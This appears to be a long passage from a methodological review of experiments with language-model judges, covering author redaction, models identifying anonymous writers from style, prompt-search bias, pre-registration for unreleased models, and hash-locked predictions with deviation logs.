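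An invented name makes the paper read naturally, but it may suggest a sex or a nationality. GPT-4o mini's higher ratings for invented economists show that even an unknown name can affect a judge's ratings. The false reference may also lead a judge that knows the 2021 paper to conclude that the author cited it incorrectly.

Removing every clue to who wrote a paper means cutting affiliations, acknowledgements, grant numbers, links to the authors' code and all self-citations. This hides the most but does the most damage. If Almond's method depends on a proof in her 2021 paper, a judge that can't see the citation may reasonably mark her down for an unsupported claim. Citing that paper in the third person, as in "We extend the estimates of Almond (2021)", would keep the evidence without revealing that she is citing herself. The judge could still guess, because people often extend their own work.

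### Separating the author's name from the damage

A redacted paper may score lower because the judge no longer knows the author or because the redaction made the paper worse. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs two controls, the unredacted paper and a version with a redaction of the same length that removes only details unrelated to the authors. The scores below are made up.

| Version | Average score out of 10 |
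|---|---|
| Unredacted | 7.0 |
| Irrelevant details removed | 6.6 |
| Authors' details removed | 6.4 |

Removing the authors' details lowers the score by 0.6 points. Removing irrelevant details instead lowers it by 0.4, so only 0.2 points come from hiding the authors. An experimenter who compared the redacted paper only with the original would have attributed the whole drop to the missing names.

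The experimenter needs the unredacted copy because both redactions might ruin the paper. If each redacted version scored 3.1, the experimenter might conclude that authorship doesn't affect the judge's scores. An unredacted score of 7.0 would show that the gaps had lowered both scores enough to hide any effect of authorship.

The irrelevant redaction should resemble the real one in more than length. For every self-citation removed from one copy, the experimenter should remove a similarly important citation of somebody else's work from the other. Where the real redaction removes the acknowledgements, the irrelevant one can remove keywords or a note on software. If the real redaction uses a marker, the irrelevant one should use it too.

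Pataranutaporn and colleagues added different names to papers they had already redacted, so the main text was the same in every version. This design is better for measuring the effect of the names, but it can't show how redaction itself affects a score, which an editor who plans to blind a judge would want to know.

### When the judge has read the paper

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to avoid papers that the judges had read in training by choosing articles published in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly after the judges' training data ended. But economists usually circulate a paper as a preprint long before a journal publishes it, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues note when discussing human referees. A judge could have read an earlier draft with the authors' names on it.

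If a judge model can identify a paper's real authors after their names are removed, its blind scores already partly reflect their reputation. False names also become less believable, because they conflict with that identification.

The simplest check is to ask the judge whether it recognises the paper, but the answer may be unreliable. In an informal experiment on AI safety papers in 2026, two models answered yes for one paper, although one of the models had been released before the paper appeared.

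As a different check, the experimenters gave seven models only the titles of four papers and asked for the authors' surnames, four times per paper. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of the five authors of one paper. They probably guessed from the topic rather than remembering the paper, because the same four people had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, and the author the models missed was the only newcomer. For two other papers, the only correct surnames were "Li" and "Wang", which are common enough to guess by chance. No model named any author of the fourth paper.

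A better check for memory is to give the model the title and authors and ask for details of the paper's contents. Asking the same questions of a model trained before the paper existed shows how many details a model can get right by guessing. The difference between remembering and guessing matters less for blinding, because a judge that correctly guesses the authors from the topic is no longer blind to who they are.

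### When the judge knows the writer

A judge can also identify the author of a text it has never seen. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that human reviewers also often recognise senior researchers in papers without names.

Early tests only required language models to match texts by the same person. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) gave models the abstract of a machine-learning paper and asked them to find others by the same author. With 50 papers by five authors, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for a random guess. When instructed to ignore topic and focus on style, it was right 53% of the time. The size of this drop is uncertain because the test used only ten groups of authors and results varied widely between them.

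A stricter test of authorship recognition used newspaper articles to control for topic. Half the pairs were by one author on different topics, and half were by different authors on the same topic. GPT-4 Turbo found about half of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it attributed to one author were correct. Another model, Baichuan2, attributed nearly every pair to one author, so it found almost all the same-author pairs without showing any ability to recognise style.

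By 2026, writers were reporting that models could identify them from their writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper described her experience in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of unpublished text, and did so again on a friend's computer. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) relays a similar report from the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel.

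Both women have published a great deal, but Stevens (2026), who calls himself a very minor internet personality, got the same result in *Claude knows who you are*. He first deleted his standing instructions, changed his display name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened a private chat. These precautions matter, since a commenter on the piece who had tried Claude on their own writing reports that it could identify them from their standing instructions alone.

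In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one participant recalls that about half of the readers who tried to get a model to identify them found that it worked. Another reports that Opus 4.7 identified him from an article, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed even with twenty guesses. These reports are anecdotes, and people have more reason to write about a model that identifies them than one that doesn't.

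Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, provide much better evidence. They gave five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest collection contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

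| Model | ICML reviewers correctly named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

These figures count names with small variations, such as a missing middle name, as correct. With exact matching, Fable's result is 50.1%. Fable also correctly named at least one author for 46% of new papers on language technology. This is easier than identifying a single reviewer, because a paper with six authors gives six chances to be right.

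The models were much better at identifying people whose writing was probably in the training data. Opus 5.5 rated how familiar each person was, given only the name. It identified the writer of 92% of the stories and 78% of the public reviews by people it rated as well known, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it rated as unknown.

A judge is most likely to recognise the author of a redacted paper when that author is prominent, and prominent names also raise scores the most. Experimenters may find that hiding these names barely changes the scores and conclude that the judge is fair, when it has recognised the authors anyway. To check, they can ask the judge in a separate session to name each redacted paper's author. If hiding names lowers scores only for papers whose authors the judge can't identify, recognition is probably keeping the other scores up.

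Rewriting a text can make its author harder to identify, but Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing with AI was only a partial defence, because the content still gives clues. A research paper's choice of problem and citations may reveal its author even if someone else wrote every sentence.

### Using unpublished texts

The best way to prevent the judge from relying on memory is to use unpublished texts written after its training data end. Desai and colleagues recommend counting from the model's release instead, because companies often continue training it on newer material after the stated cut-off.

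Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, plan a comparison of this kind for the Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to publicly evaluate research. They are starting with 59 papers that already have published evaluations, and will then move to papers whose evaluations are not yet public, so that a model can't have read the evaluations. But many of the papers come from public archives, so a model may still have read them and seen who wrote them.

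A judge can identify the writer of an unpublished text if it has encountered their other work, as the ICML reviews show, so the texts should be by little-known writers as well as unpublished. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. An experimenter can screen writers in the same way, by asking the judge about their names in separate sessions before collecting any verdicts.

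Using unpublished papers makes the study more expensive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could compare their judges' ratings with the rank of the journal that had published each paper, but an unpublished paper has no journal rank. Researchers who want to check whether a verdict is right therefore have to pay experts to read the papers. Little-known authors may also write different kinds of papers than famous authors do, so the results may not apply to the submissions where prestige matters most.

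Another disadvantage of new texts is that a language model may have helped write them. A judge might then respond to its own style, even though the experimenter wanted to study human authors. Collecting drafts or watching people write would reduce this risk but take more work.

Once the experimenter publishes the texts to let others check the results, later models may train on them, so repeating the study with those models will require new texts.

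## Pre-registering an experiment for a model not yet released

Using unpublished texts ensures that the judge hasn't seen the material before, but an experimenter can still try prompts on a released model in private before registering one of them. The experimenter would then already know the result, even though everything in the registration was true and the published sessions were new.

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) makes the case for pre-registration in language research. It notes that researchers in the field keep reusing the same public datasets, so most of the data exist before the plan does. It concludes that registering is typically still fine as long as the systems' outputs don't exist yet, a condition that an already released judge doesn't meet.

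### Searching for a wanted result

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which used a model in place of human subjects, warned early on that researchers could try many prompts and report only the favourable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls this practice PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") and suggests that researchers may do it without realising.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such a search succeeds. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 models with five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

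In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. In 68.3% of cases where human labels showed a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. The models are now old, and human labels contain errors too. But the search was small, and a determined researcher could try hundreds of prompts.

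Each of the seven best models wrongly found a difference for 26% to 30% of the hypotheses where none existed. If the 35 or more combinations of these models with prompts had gone wrong independently, practically every hypothesis would have had at least one false result, but about 30% had no false results. The errors must therefore cluster, with many models going wrong on the same hypotheses, which matters for any remedy that relies on changing the model.

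Searching for a favourable result is harder to expose with a model than with people. If a psychologist gets a lucky result in a pilot and then registers the study, new participants will often fail to reproduce it. A model judging the same texts with the same prompt and settings tends to repeat its verdicts, so a lucky result is likely to recur. Publishing the code, one of the remedies in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doesn't help much, because anyone who reruns it will probably get the same result.

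Its other remedy, presenting results under many versions of the prompt, helps more. Baumann and colleagues similarly advise researchers to register every combination of model, prompt and settings, and to report them all. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers still choose which versions to include, so they can pick ones that give flattering results.

### The first eligible model

Thomas and colleagues propose using a model that nobody could have searched. Their protocol works as follows:

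1. The researcher tries out the study on current models and settles the prompts, settings and analysis.
2. The researcher registers the whole procedure, with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a company releases a model that meets the rule.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

The protocol allows any amount of searching in step 1, because the result that counts comes from step 4.

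A vague eligibility rule, such as "a capable new model", would let the researcher skip a release that gave unwelcome results. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits that an outsider can check, such as a price per token or a minimum benchmark score. Under their own registration, general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were eligible, but small and specialised versions were not. If several eligible models came out together, the study would use the one that OpenRouter listed first.

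The standard AsPredicted form covers whether data exist, the hypothesis, outcome, conditions, analyses, exclusions and sample size. The table below lists what a study of a judge model not yet released should add. Most of these additions follow Thomas and colleagues' template, but the unit of analysis, stopping rule and scope come from Lin's checklist.

| Part of the registration | What to add |
|---|---|
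| Existing data | A statement that no outputs exist, because nobody has released the model |
| Eligible models | Families, excluded versions, checkable limits, and rules for ties, new families and withdrawn models |
| Conditions | The full text of every prompt and label, the sampling settings, and whether the judge sees one text or several at a time |
| Outcome | A formula over valid replies, and a definition of "valid" |
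| Exclusions | When to repeat a failed request, when to drop it, and how many failures rule out the model |
| Texts | The number of texts and the dataset version, so that others can find the exact items |
| Analysis | The statistical test, the unit of analysis, the correction for testing several hypotheses, and the rule for stopping |
| Scope | The models, versions and dates that the conclusion will cover, and any follow-ups on later models |

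The unit of analysis is easy to overlook. A judge that scores 50 essays 20 times each produces 1,000 scores, but there are still only 50 essays. An analyst who treats the scores as 1,000 independent observations will often mistake chance for an effect.

### Two tasks with nothing to find

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed tasks in which any positive result had to be false. In one task, models read 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and labelled each as written by a human or an AI. The researchers recorded a false positive if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

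In the other task, a hypothetical researcher claims that an intervention made people eat less. Models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and chose the day with fewer calories. There had been no intervention, and the second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs. For this task, a result counted as false if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

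Each task had 11 configurations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were leading, such as one that described the second day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. Other configurations changed the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or put ten items in one request.

The researchers ran 14 existing models, registered the study on 25 March 2026, and then ran the six eligible models that came out by 27 May. Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

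| Test | False results | Absent on the next model | Share absent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (54% to 88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58% to 84%) |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (49% to 97%) |

Only the registered run fully follows the protocol, and it is also included in the two rows above it. Its confirmatory model, Grok 4.20, was released six days after the registration. The seven false results came from the model before it, GPT 5.4. With only seven cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

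GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration, so it wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. Its omission didn't make the protocol look better. GPT 5.3 Chat, released two days earlier, had produced five false results, and none of them recurred on Grok 4.20.

Grok 4.20 also produced four false results that GPT 5.4 had not. With one diary prompt, for example, GPT 5.4 chose the second day 51% of the time and Grok 58%. A researcher who had registered that prompt without searching would still have got a false result with Grok.

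### Why false results fail to recur

The bar of 53 out of 100 in the diary task is low, because a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If every result in this task were an independent set of coin tosses, about 69% of false results would fail to recur, close to the observed 72.7%.

The models' own results give a similar benchmark. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached the bar. If a false result on one model did not help predict the result on the next, 76% of false results would fail to recur. The observed figure lies between the two benchmarks, so most false results in this task appear to be due to chance.

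Thomas and colleagues explain that a result based on 100 valid answers must reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the higher of these, 62.9%, would be significant given its number of valid answers, which was 62. Seven of the 32 results that counted as successes under the protocol were one answer short of the bar.

The researchers chose a low threshold so that they could detect small shifts, and they report that the protocol also does well with higher thresholds. But raising the threshold makes a chance result less likely to recur. At 59 out of 100, about 96% of false results from a fair coin would fail to recur, so a high success rate at that threshold isn't evidence that using a new model gives special protection.

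Some configurations produced false results repeatedly. The few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples before the question, accounted for eight of the 44 false results in the diary task. Five of those recurred on the next model. The examples may have biased several models towards the second day.

In another configuration, "low top-p", five of seven false results recurred, which is harder to explain. Top-p restricts a model to its most likely next words, but the temperature was zero, at which a model should already pick the single most likely word. This configuration should therefore have behaved like the plain prompt, whose five false results all disappeared. Since two nearly identical configurations differed so much, the figures for any single configuration are not very reliable. In the other nine, including the plain prompt, only two of 29 false results recurred.

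False results were more persistent with the peer reviews. Of the 197 usable results, 23 (12%) reached the 3% bar, so about 88% of false results would have disappeared if models erred independently, but only 74% did. When the prompt contained ten reviews, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 3% of them as AI, and so did the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model after that, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. A researcher who had registered this prompt after trying it on Gemini would have seemed to confirm a false result.

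Testing a new model therefore protects well against luck but less well against an error that models share. This fits the clustering in the results of Baumann and colleagues. Every model judged the same 100 reviews or diary pairs, so the results are not independent. This makes the exact strength of the pattern uncertain, and the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

The protocol may still be useful even if it protects only against luck, because searching many configurations for the best score favours lucky results. Suppose 11 configurations behave like independent fair coins. The chance that at least one reaches 53 out of 100 is 98%, so a researcher who can pick the best will almost always have something to report. If the researcher registers one configuration and runs it on the next model, the chance is 31%. With a threshold of 59, the chance falls from 39% to about 4%. The reduction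 comes from committing to a single new result, and the remaining risk depends on how strict the registered test is.

A lucky result should also usually disappear if the researcher ran the registered prompt on the old model with 100 new pairs of diaries. Thomas and colleagues didn't make this comparison for their false results, so their experiment can't show how much of the protection comes from changing the model. The practical advantage of a new model is that its release date is public, whereas readers have to trust a researcher who claims never to have tried the new texts.

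Researchers would still need to pre-register an experiment even if they waited for a better model. Models seem to be improving at the peer-review task, since none of the five released after Grok 4.20 reached the 3% bar. But across both tasks, four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search through configurations would find it.

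### Getting round the protocol

A dishonest researcher would choose a configuration strategically rather than at random. Thomas and colleagues tried registering the one with the strongest false result on the latest model, and the one that had produced a false result on the most models so far. At least 60% of the false results still failed to recur. The researcher might also accept models from only one company, hoping they share the same weaknesses. At least half of the false results failed to recur for every company, but some of these groups were very small.

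A more effective method would be to register all 11 configurations separately, keep the registrations private, and publish only the one that worked. This would bring the chance of a false result back to 98% under the coin-toss assumption. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework, another registry, makes registrations public after an embargo. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, that embargo can last four years, and AsPredicted lets researchers keep a registration private indefinitely. A journal could ask authors to list every related registration, but it would have to trust that the list was complete.

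Outside testers may already have access to an unreleased model, so the registration should also state that nobody on the team has used any of the eligible models.

A protocol that prevents false results could also reject real ones. To check this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diary pairs so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. When one model had detected an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did when retested on resampled pairs. The confidence intervals overlapped at every strength of effect, so a large loss of real effects is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

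A researcher who registered on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5, for the next eligible model. Judging by the release dates, one who accepted only Anthropic's models would have waited about 28 days on average.

### A result about a different judge

The larger drawback is that the confirmed result concerns the next model, not the one the researcher first studied. This hardly matters in the diary task, where the researcher uses the model to measure whether people ate less. That is a fact about the people, so any good model should find it.

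In a study of label effects, by contrast, the judge itself is the subject, and judges differ, as the opposite self-preferences in Popov's second study show. If a researcher registers an effect found in one judge and the next judge doesn't show it, the original finding may have been luck, or the new judge may be fairer. A school that uses the old model to mark essays would learn little about its own marks from the new result.

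The researcher can reduce this problem by also running the registered procedure on the old model, using new texts that a third party withholds until after registration. An effect that appears in both models is probably general, at least among similar judges. If it appears only in the old model, it is more likely a real feature of that judge, and if it appears in neither, the original result was probably luck. The evidence about the old model depends on trusting the third party, but it answers the question the school would ask.

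### Whether registration is worth the trouble

Researchers in this field disagreed about pre-registration before anyone proposed using it for unreleased models. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found that only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, mentioned pre-registration. They argued that it separates confirmatory research, which tests a prediction, from exploratory research.

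They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. This gives negative results the same chance of being published as positive ones, and reviewers can point out mistakes before anyone pays for the experiment. But they accepted that researchers can't foresee everything, that a dishonest researcher could register a study they had already run, and that a detailed plan doesn't make a theory any better.

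Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports pre-registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart objects that researchers can explore the data first and then register only what they found. The next-model protocol addresses this objection because researchers register before the model is released. Socart also objects that if registration must come before the data, each dataset can support only one registered study. The protocol eases this problem too, because a new model produces new outputs from old texts, provided it hasn't trained on those texts.

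Socart also argues that negative results need more work than positive ones. One success shows that a technique can help, but showing that it doesn't help requires trying it in many settings. Similarly, the claim that a judge ignores names covers every name and every way of presenting it, and a single label can disprove it. Registration can't remove that burden, but the plan can specify which labels the claim covers and how small an effect counts as none.

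People might also rush to register ideas to claim them, which could discourage others from testing the same thing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggested private registrations for researchers who fear losing an idea to a rival. But privacy also makes it easier to register several versions and reveal only one, which makes selective reporting harder to prevent.

Socart also fears that public predictions would make researchers defensive, because they would have a reputation to protect, and too cautious to register anything they didn't expect to work. Neither side offers much evidence on this from language research.

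Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require pre-registration only for confirmatory work in which a false result could do serious harm, such as research on medical or legal decision support. They argue that mistakes in other work do little harm because other researchers can quickly repeat the experiment and correct them.

That argument is weaker for language-model judges, because rerunning a prompt that somebody found by searching will often reproduce the false result. Registration also involves less work and waiting than in 2023, at least in its simple form without peer review, which takes one form and a week or two. A judge that marks exams or screens research papers can affect people's careers, so a confirmatory study of its fairness arguably belongs in the high-risk group anyway. Both sides agree that exploratory studies don't need registration, as long as their authors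 label them as exploratory.

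## Predictions locked by file hash: tests of physics in invented worlds

A registration form describes a plan in words, so the prompts, marking rules and scripts can still change afterwards. Some researchers therefore lock the files themselves. Zhang (2026) did this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tested whether three models could work out the laws of an unfamiliar world.

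### Three worlds with different laws

A model that has read physics textbooks may repeat the right answer without working it out, so Zhang changed the laws. In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, from the swing of a spring to the temperature of a sealed cup.

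Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer these laws, which they never saw, from 10 or 12 everyday observations, without using words such as "inertia" or "energy". In three further sessions, they rewrote their rules so that others could apply them, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed their own work for errors. Only the finished text passed from one session to the next.

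Zhang ran 15 trials in each world, five per model. A trial passed only if the rules, the rewritten version and every prediction met the criteria. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised. Six trials passed in both the F = mv world and Aristotle's, and none passed in Decay World. In Decay World, the models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were the wrong size.

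### What the lock covered

A criterion written in ordinary language, such as whether a set of rules "explains" the observations, is easy to relax. Zhang therefore wrote a file before collecting data in each world, containing the predictions, the criteria for passing each stage, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the responses.

Zhang computed the file's SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 letters and digits, and wrote it at the top of the file. Adding the hash changes the file, so the calculation has to skip that line, and anyone repeating it has to do the same. Zhang then used git to tag that saved version of the project with a name such as "prereg-03_decay-locked". An automatic check recomputes the hash whenever somebody saves or submits a change, and rejects the change if the new hash differs from the one at the top of the file.

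Suppose a response narrowly fails and someone relaxes the criterion. The file's hash no longer matches the one at the top, so the check blocks the edit. They could replace the hash at the top too, and the check would then accept the edit, but the tagged original would still be in git's history for readers to compare. However, the owner of a repository can move a tag and rewrite the history, so this protection is reliable only if somebody else already has a copy. Zhang's paper prints the hashes, which makes it hard to change the files after publication but doesn't show that they existed before the sessions.

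If Zhang found a flaw after running an experiment, the locked file stayed unchanged, and Zhang wrote a new version with its own tag and hash and marked any results from it. The F = mv and Aristotelian worlds each have two locked versions. The second version adds a paragraph to the first prompt, asking for as few rules as possible and for links between them. GPT-5.5's rules for the F = mv world had failed the test of organisation in every trial, but with the new paragraph they passed in two of five.

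The main results for both worlds come from the second version. Zhang locked it before running its sessions, but wrote it knowing how the same models had answered the same observations. Readers can see this from the two locked files, but the second version is still less independent of the data than the first.

The locked file also recorded a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Zhang had expected that models in Decay World would most often fail the first stage by inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, that drains away. Only one of the eight failures was of this kind, while four came from missing that the same rate applies to everything. Without a locked file, a researcher could easily have presented the more common failure as the expected one.

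### Two judges and a human tie-breaker

Two judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, marked every response in separate sessions. The locked plan required a human audit of every disagreement if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of the verdicts for a world, which they did in all three worlds. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human auditor on the content of the responses in the first audited round.

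| World | Disagreements | Claude judge matched | GPT judge matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The judge that did better in the Aristotelian world did worse in the other two. The drop from 14 of 17 to 2 of 12 is too large to be luck if the cases are independent. However, the prompts and criteria also differed between worlds, so the physics may not be the cause.

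These figures don't measure the judges' overall accuracy. When two judges disagree about a pass or a fail, one of them must be right, so the two columns always add up to the number of disagreements. If both judges passed a bad response, nobody checked it. Auditing a random sample of the agreed verdicts would have shown how often this happened. Zhang also notes that the judges come from the same families as two of the tested models, and that the study doesn't measure self-preference separately.

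The GPT judge had particular trouble in Decay World, which had the longest list of banned words. It was told to look for those exact words, but it sometimes quoted one that the response didn't contain or objected to a word that wasn't on the list. Zhang found one of these faults in 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts. Only 12 of the 18 were wrong, so at least four of the six correct verdicts also relied on a faulty reason.

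A simple program that searched for each banned word and its variants would have avoided both faults. Locking the judging method prevented Zhang from changing it to suit the results, but it couldn't make the method good. Zhang therefore describes pre-registration as a minimum standard.

The models were also unreliable judges of their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported that there was none.

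### A committed record step by step

A researcher can make a committed record for something as small as "model A will prefer version 2". The steps are:

1. Write the file. It should include the prompt, both versions of the text and the rule for deciding whether the prediction was right. For example, model A will compare the versions in 100 sessions, with version 2 first in half of them, and the prediction holds if it chooses version 2 at least 60 times.
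2. Add a random string and keep it secret.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that another organisation records the date.
5. Run the sessions.
6. Publish the file, including the random string.
7. Let readers recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random string stops people from checking guesses at the prediction against the hash. If the file contained only the sentence "model A will prefer version 2", anyone could hash that sentence and the same sentence with "version 1", and see which matched the published hash. A string of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. A researcher with no reason to hide the prediction can skip the random string and publish the whole file at the start.

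The hash prevents the researcher from switching predictions. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file that said "version 1" would fail the check. The check also fails if a text editor merely adds a blank line or changes the line endings, so the researcher should share the original file rather than a pasted copy.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how models turn written theories into programs, includes the commands for recomputing its hash. Its sealed plan still includes the statement that it contains no results. That was true when the researchers sealed the plan and is now false, but correcting it would have changed the hash.

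They dated the hash with two kinds of outside timestamp. One follows the RFC 3161 standard, in which a timestamping service signs the hash together with the time. The other, OpenTimestamps, uses Bitcoin's public ledger to show that a hash existed by a certain date.

Researchers can also register file hashes on the Open Science Framework (OSF). *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting anomalies, did so four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. The registrations stayed private until the paper appeared, and readers can now compare the released plan with the first hash. Only private records show when later follow-up work was done.

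A reliably dated file doesn't help much if the researcher then runs different code. To prevent this, *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used code that would collect data only if it was running, unmodified, from the locked version. The researchers registered the protocol with OSF before each round.

Step 6 matters as much as the date. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, published the hashes of its plans but provides the plans themselves only on request. Any copy released later must match the hashes, but readers can't check that the paper describes its predictions correctly until they have one.

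### What four records prove

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when it was computed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, makes this point about his own study of how a small model, Qwen3-8B, keeps count over a 400-step task. He hashed eleven planning documents, and all eleven match their hashes. But the dates come from his own computer, and he computed one of the hashes after reading the results it was supposed to precede.

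Serval had saved the rule for that test about four hours earlier, after he got the idea for it from three preliminary runs. He therefore describes the test as developed on preliminary data, not as pre-registered. A reader with only the hash could not have known about the preliminary runs.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, give the exact times when they froze the plans for four studies. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the program that reads its answers. Xu and Chen froze the first plan on 30 September 2026 at 06:53:11 UTC and recorded its hash and the time in a commit (a saved version of the project). Like Serval's dates, a commit's time comes from the researchers' own computer, so it isn't trustworthy just because it is precise.

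The researchers registered the fourth study with OSF, which gave its plan an outside date. That date didn't cover files they were supposed to lock later, and they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication call to the model. They recorded this as deviation D001 and now treat all of that study's results as descriptive.

A hash check can also fail when nobody has cheated. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's manner changes during long coding sessions. They published hashes for 15 planning documents, then made anonymous copies for reviewers by replacing the author line with a placeholder. Nine documents had no author line and passed the check, but the other six failed. Ding and colleagues report that all 15 originals pass, but a reviewer with only the redacted copies can't tell whether a check failed because a name was removed or because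 a prediction was altered.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) partly addresses this by publishing separate hashes for its anonymised copies and noting what the researchers redacted. This shows that reviewers received the intended copies, but not that the redactions were the only changes. It would be simpler to hash a file without the authors' names.

Two of the ContextEcho documents are also marked as drafts awaiting signature. A hash can show that a draft hasn't changed, but not that anyone had agreed to follow it.

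In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give the fullest account of how predictions turned out. They tested how well judges find errors in a text with and without its source material. They committed 37 predictions in 17 rounds, which they count as 83 separate clauses because many predictions had several parts.

| Outcome | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Met its target | 32 |
| Missed its target, but not badly enough to count as a failure | 28 |
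| Met its stated condition for failure | 18 |
| Clear effect in the opposite direction | 3 |
| Not run | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues tested 81 clauses, of which 32 (40%) met their targets, although 50 went in the predicted direction. In one case, they expected a judge to become less accurate when they hid the question from it, but its accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points.

They name the two clauses they didn't run. One concerned Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, and they stopped that run after 30 of 400 items because of the cost. The other, part of their sixth prediction, concerned a program that looks for errors without using a language model.

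Readers can't verify when any of these predictions were written, because the repository was private and Kumar and colleagues hadn't uploaded it anywhere when they prepared the paper. They committed one prediction at 01:43 on 29 August, and the run that tested it finished at 02:00, so the claim that the prediction came first depends on a gap of at most 17 minutes, as recorded by their own clock. They call their records "internal pre-commitments" rather than a pre-registration.

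The misses are still some evidence of honesty, since someone inventing predictions after seeing the results would have little reason to get 49 of 81 wrong. But they support the record as a whole more than any particular success, because a researcher could add a few predictions written after the results were known to a list of honest failures.

### Recording changes to the plan

Plans often need to change, and a deviation log records each change with its date and reason. It should also record what the researchers had seen by then. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of how often models invent the names of software packages, has a 20-entry log. The researchers wrote 13 entries before their first live check of whether the packages existed, and six after it but before seeing any results for the groups they were comparing. The last entry records a safety check made after the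 analysis.

The order matters because a researcher who hasn't seen any results can't choose changes to improve them. But these dates also come from the researchers' own computer. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* avoids part of this problem by including its amendments file in the hashes it registered with OSF.

Researchers may also discover that a locked criterion was badly designed. Serval had decided that one treatment would count as a repair if errors showed no statistically significant rise during the task. With too little data, even a real rise is unlikely to reach significance, so a smaller experiment was more likely to meet the criterion. The treatment still failed. Serval keeps the original criterion, reports the result under it and explains the flaw.

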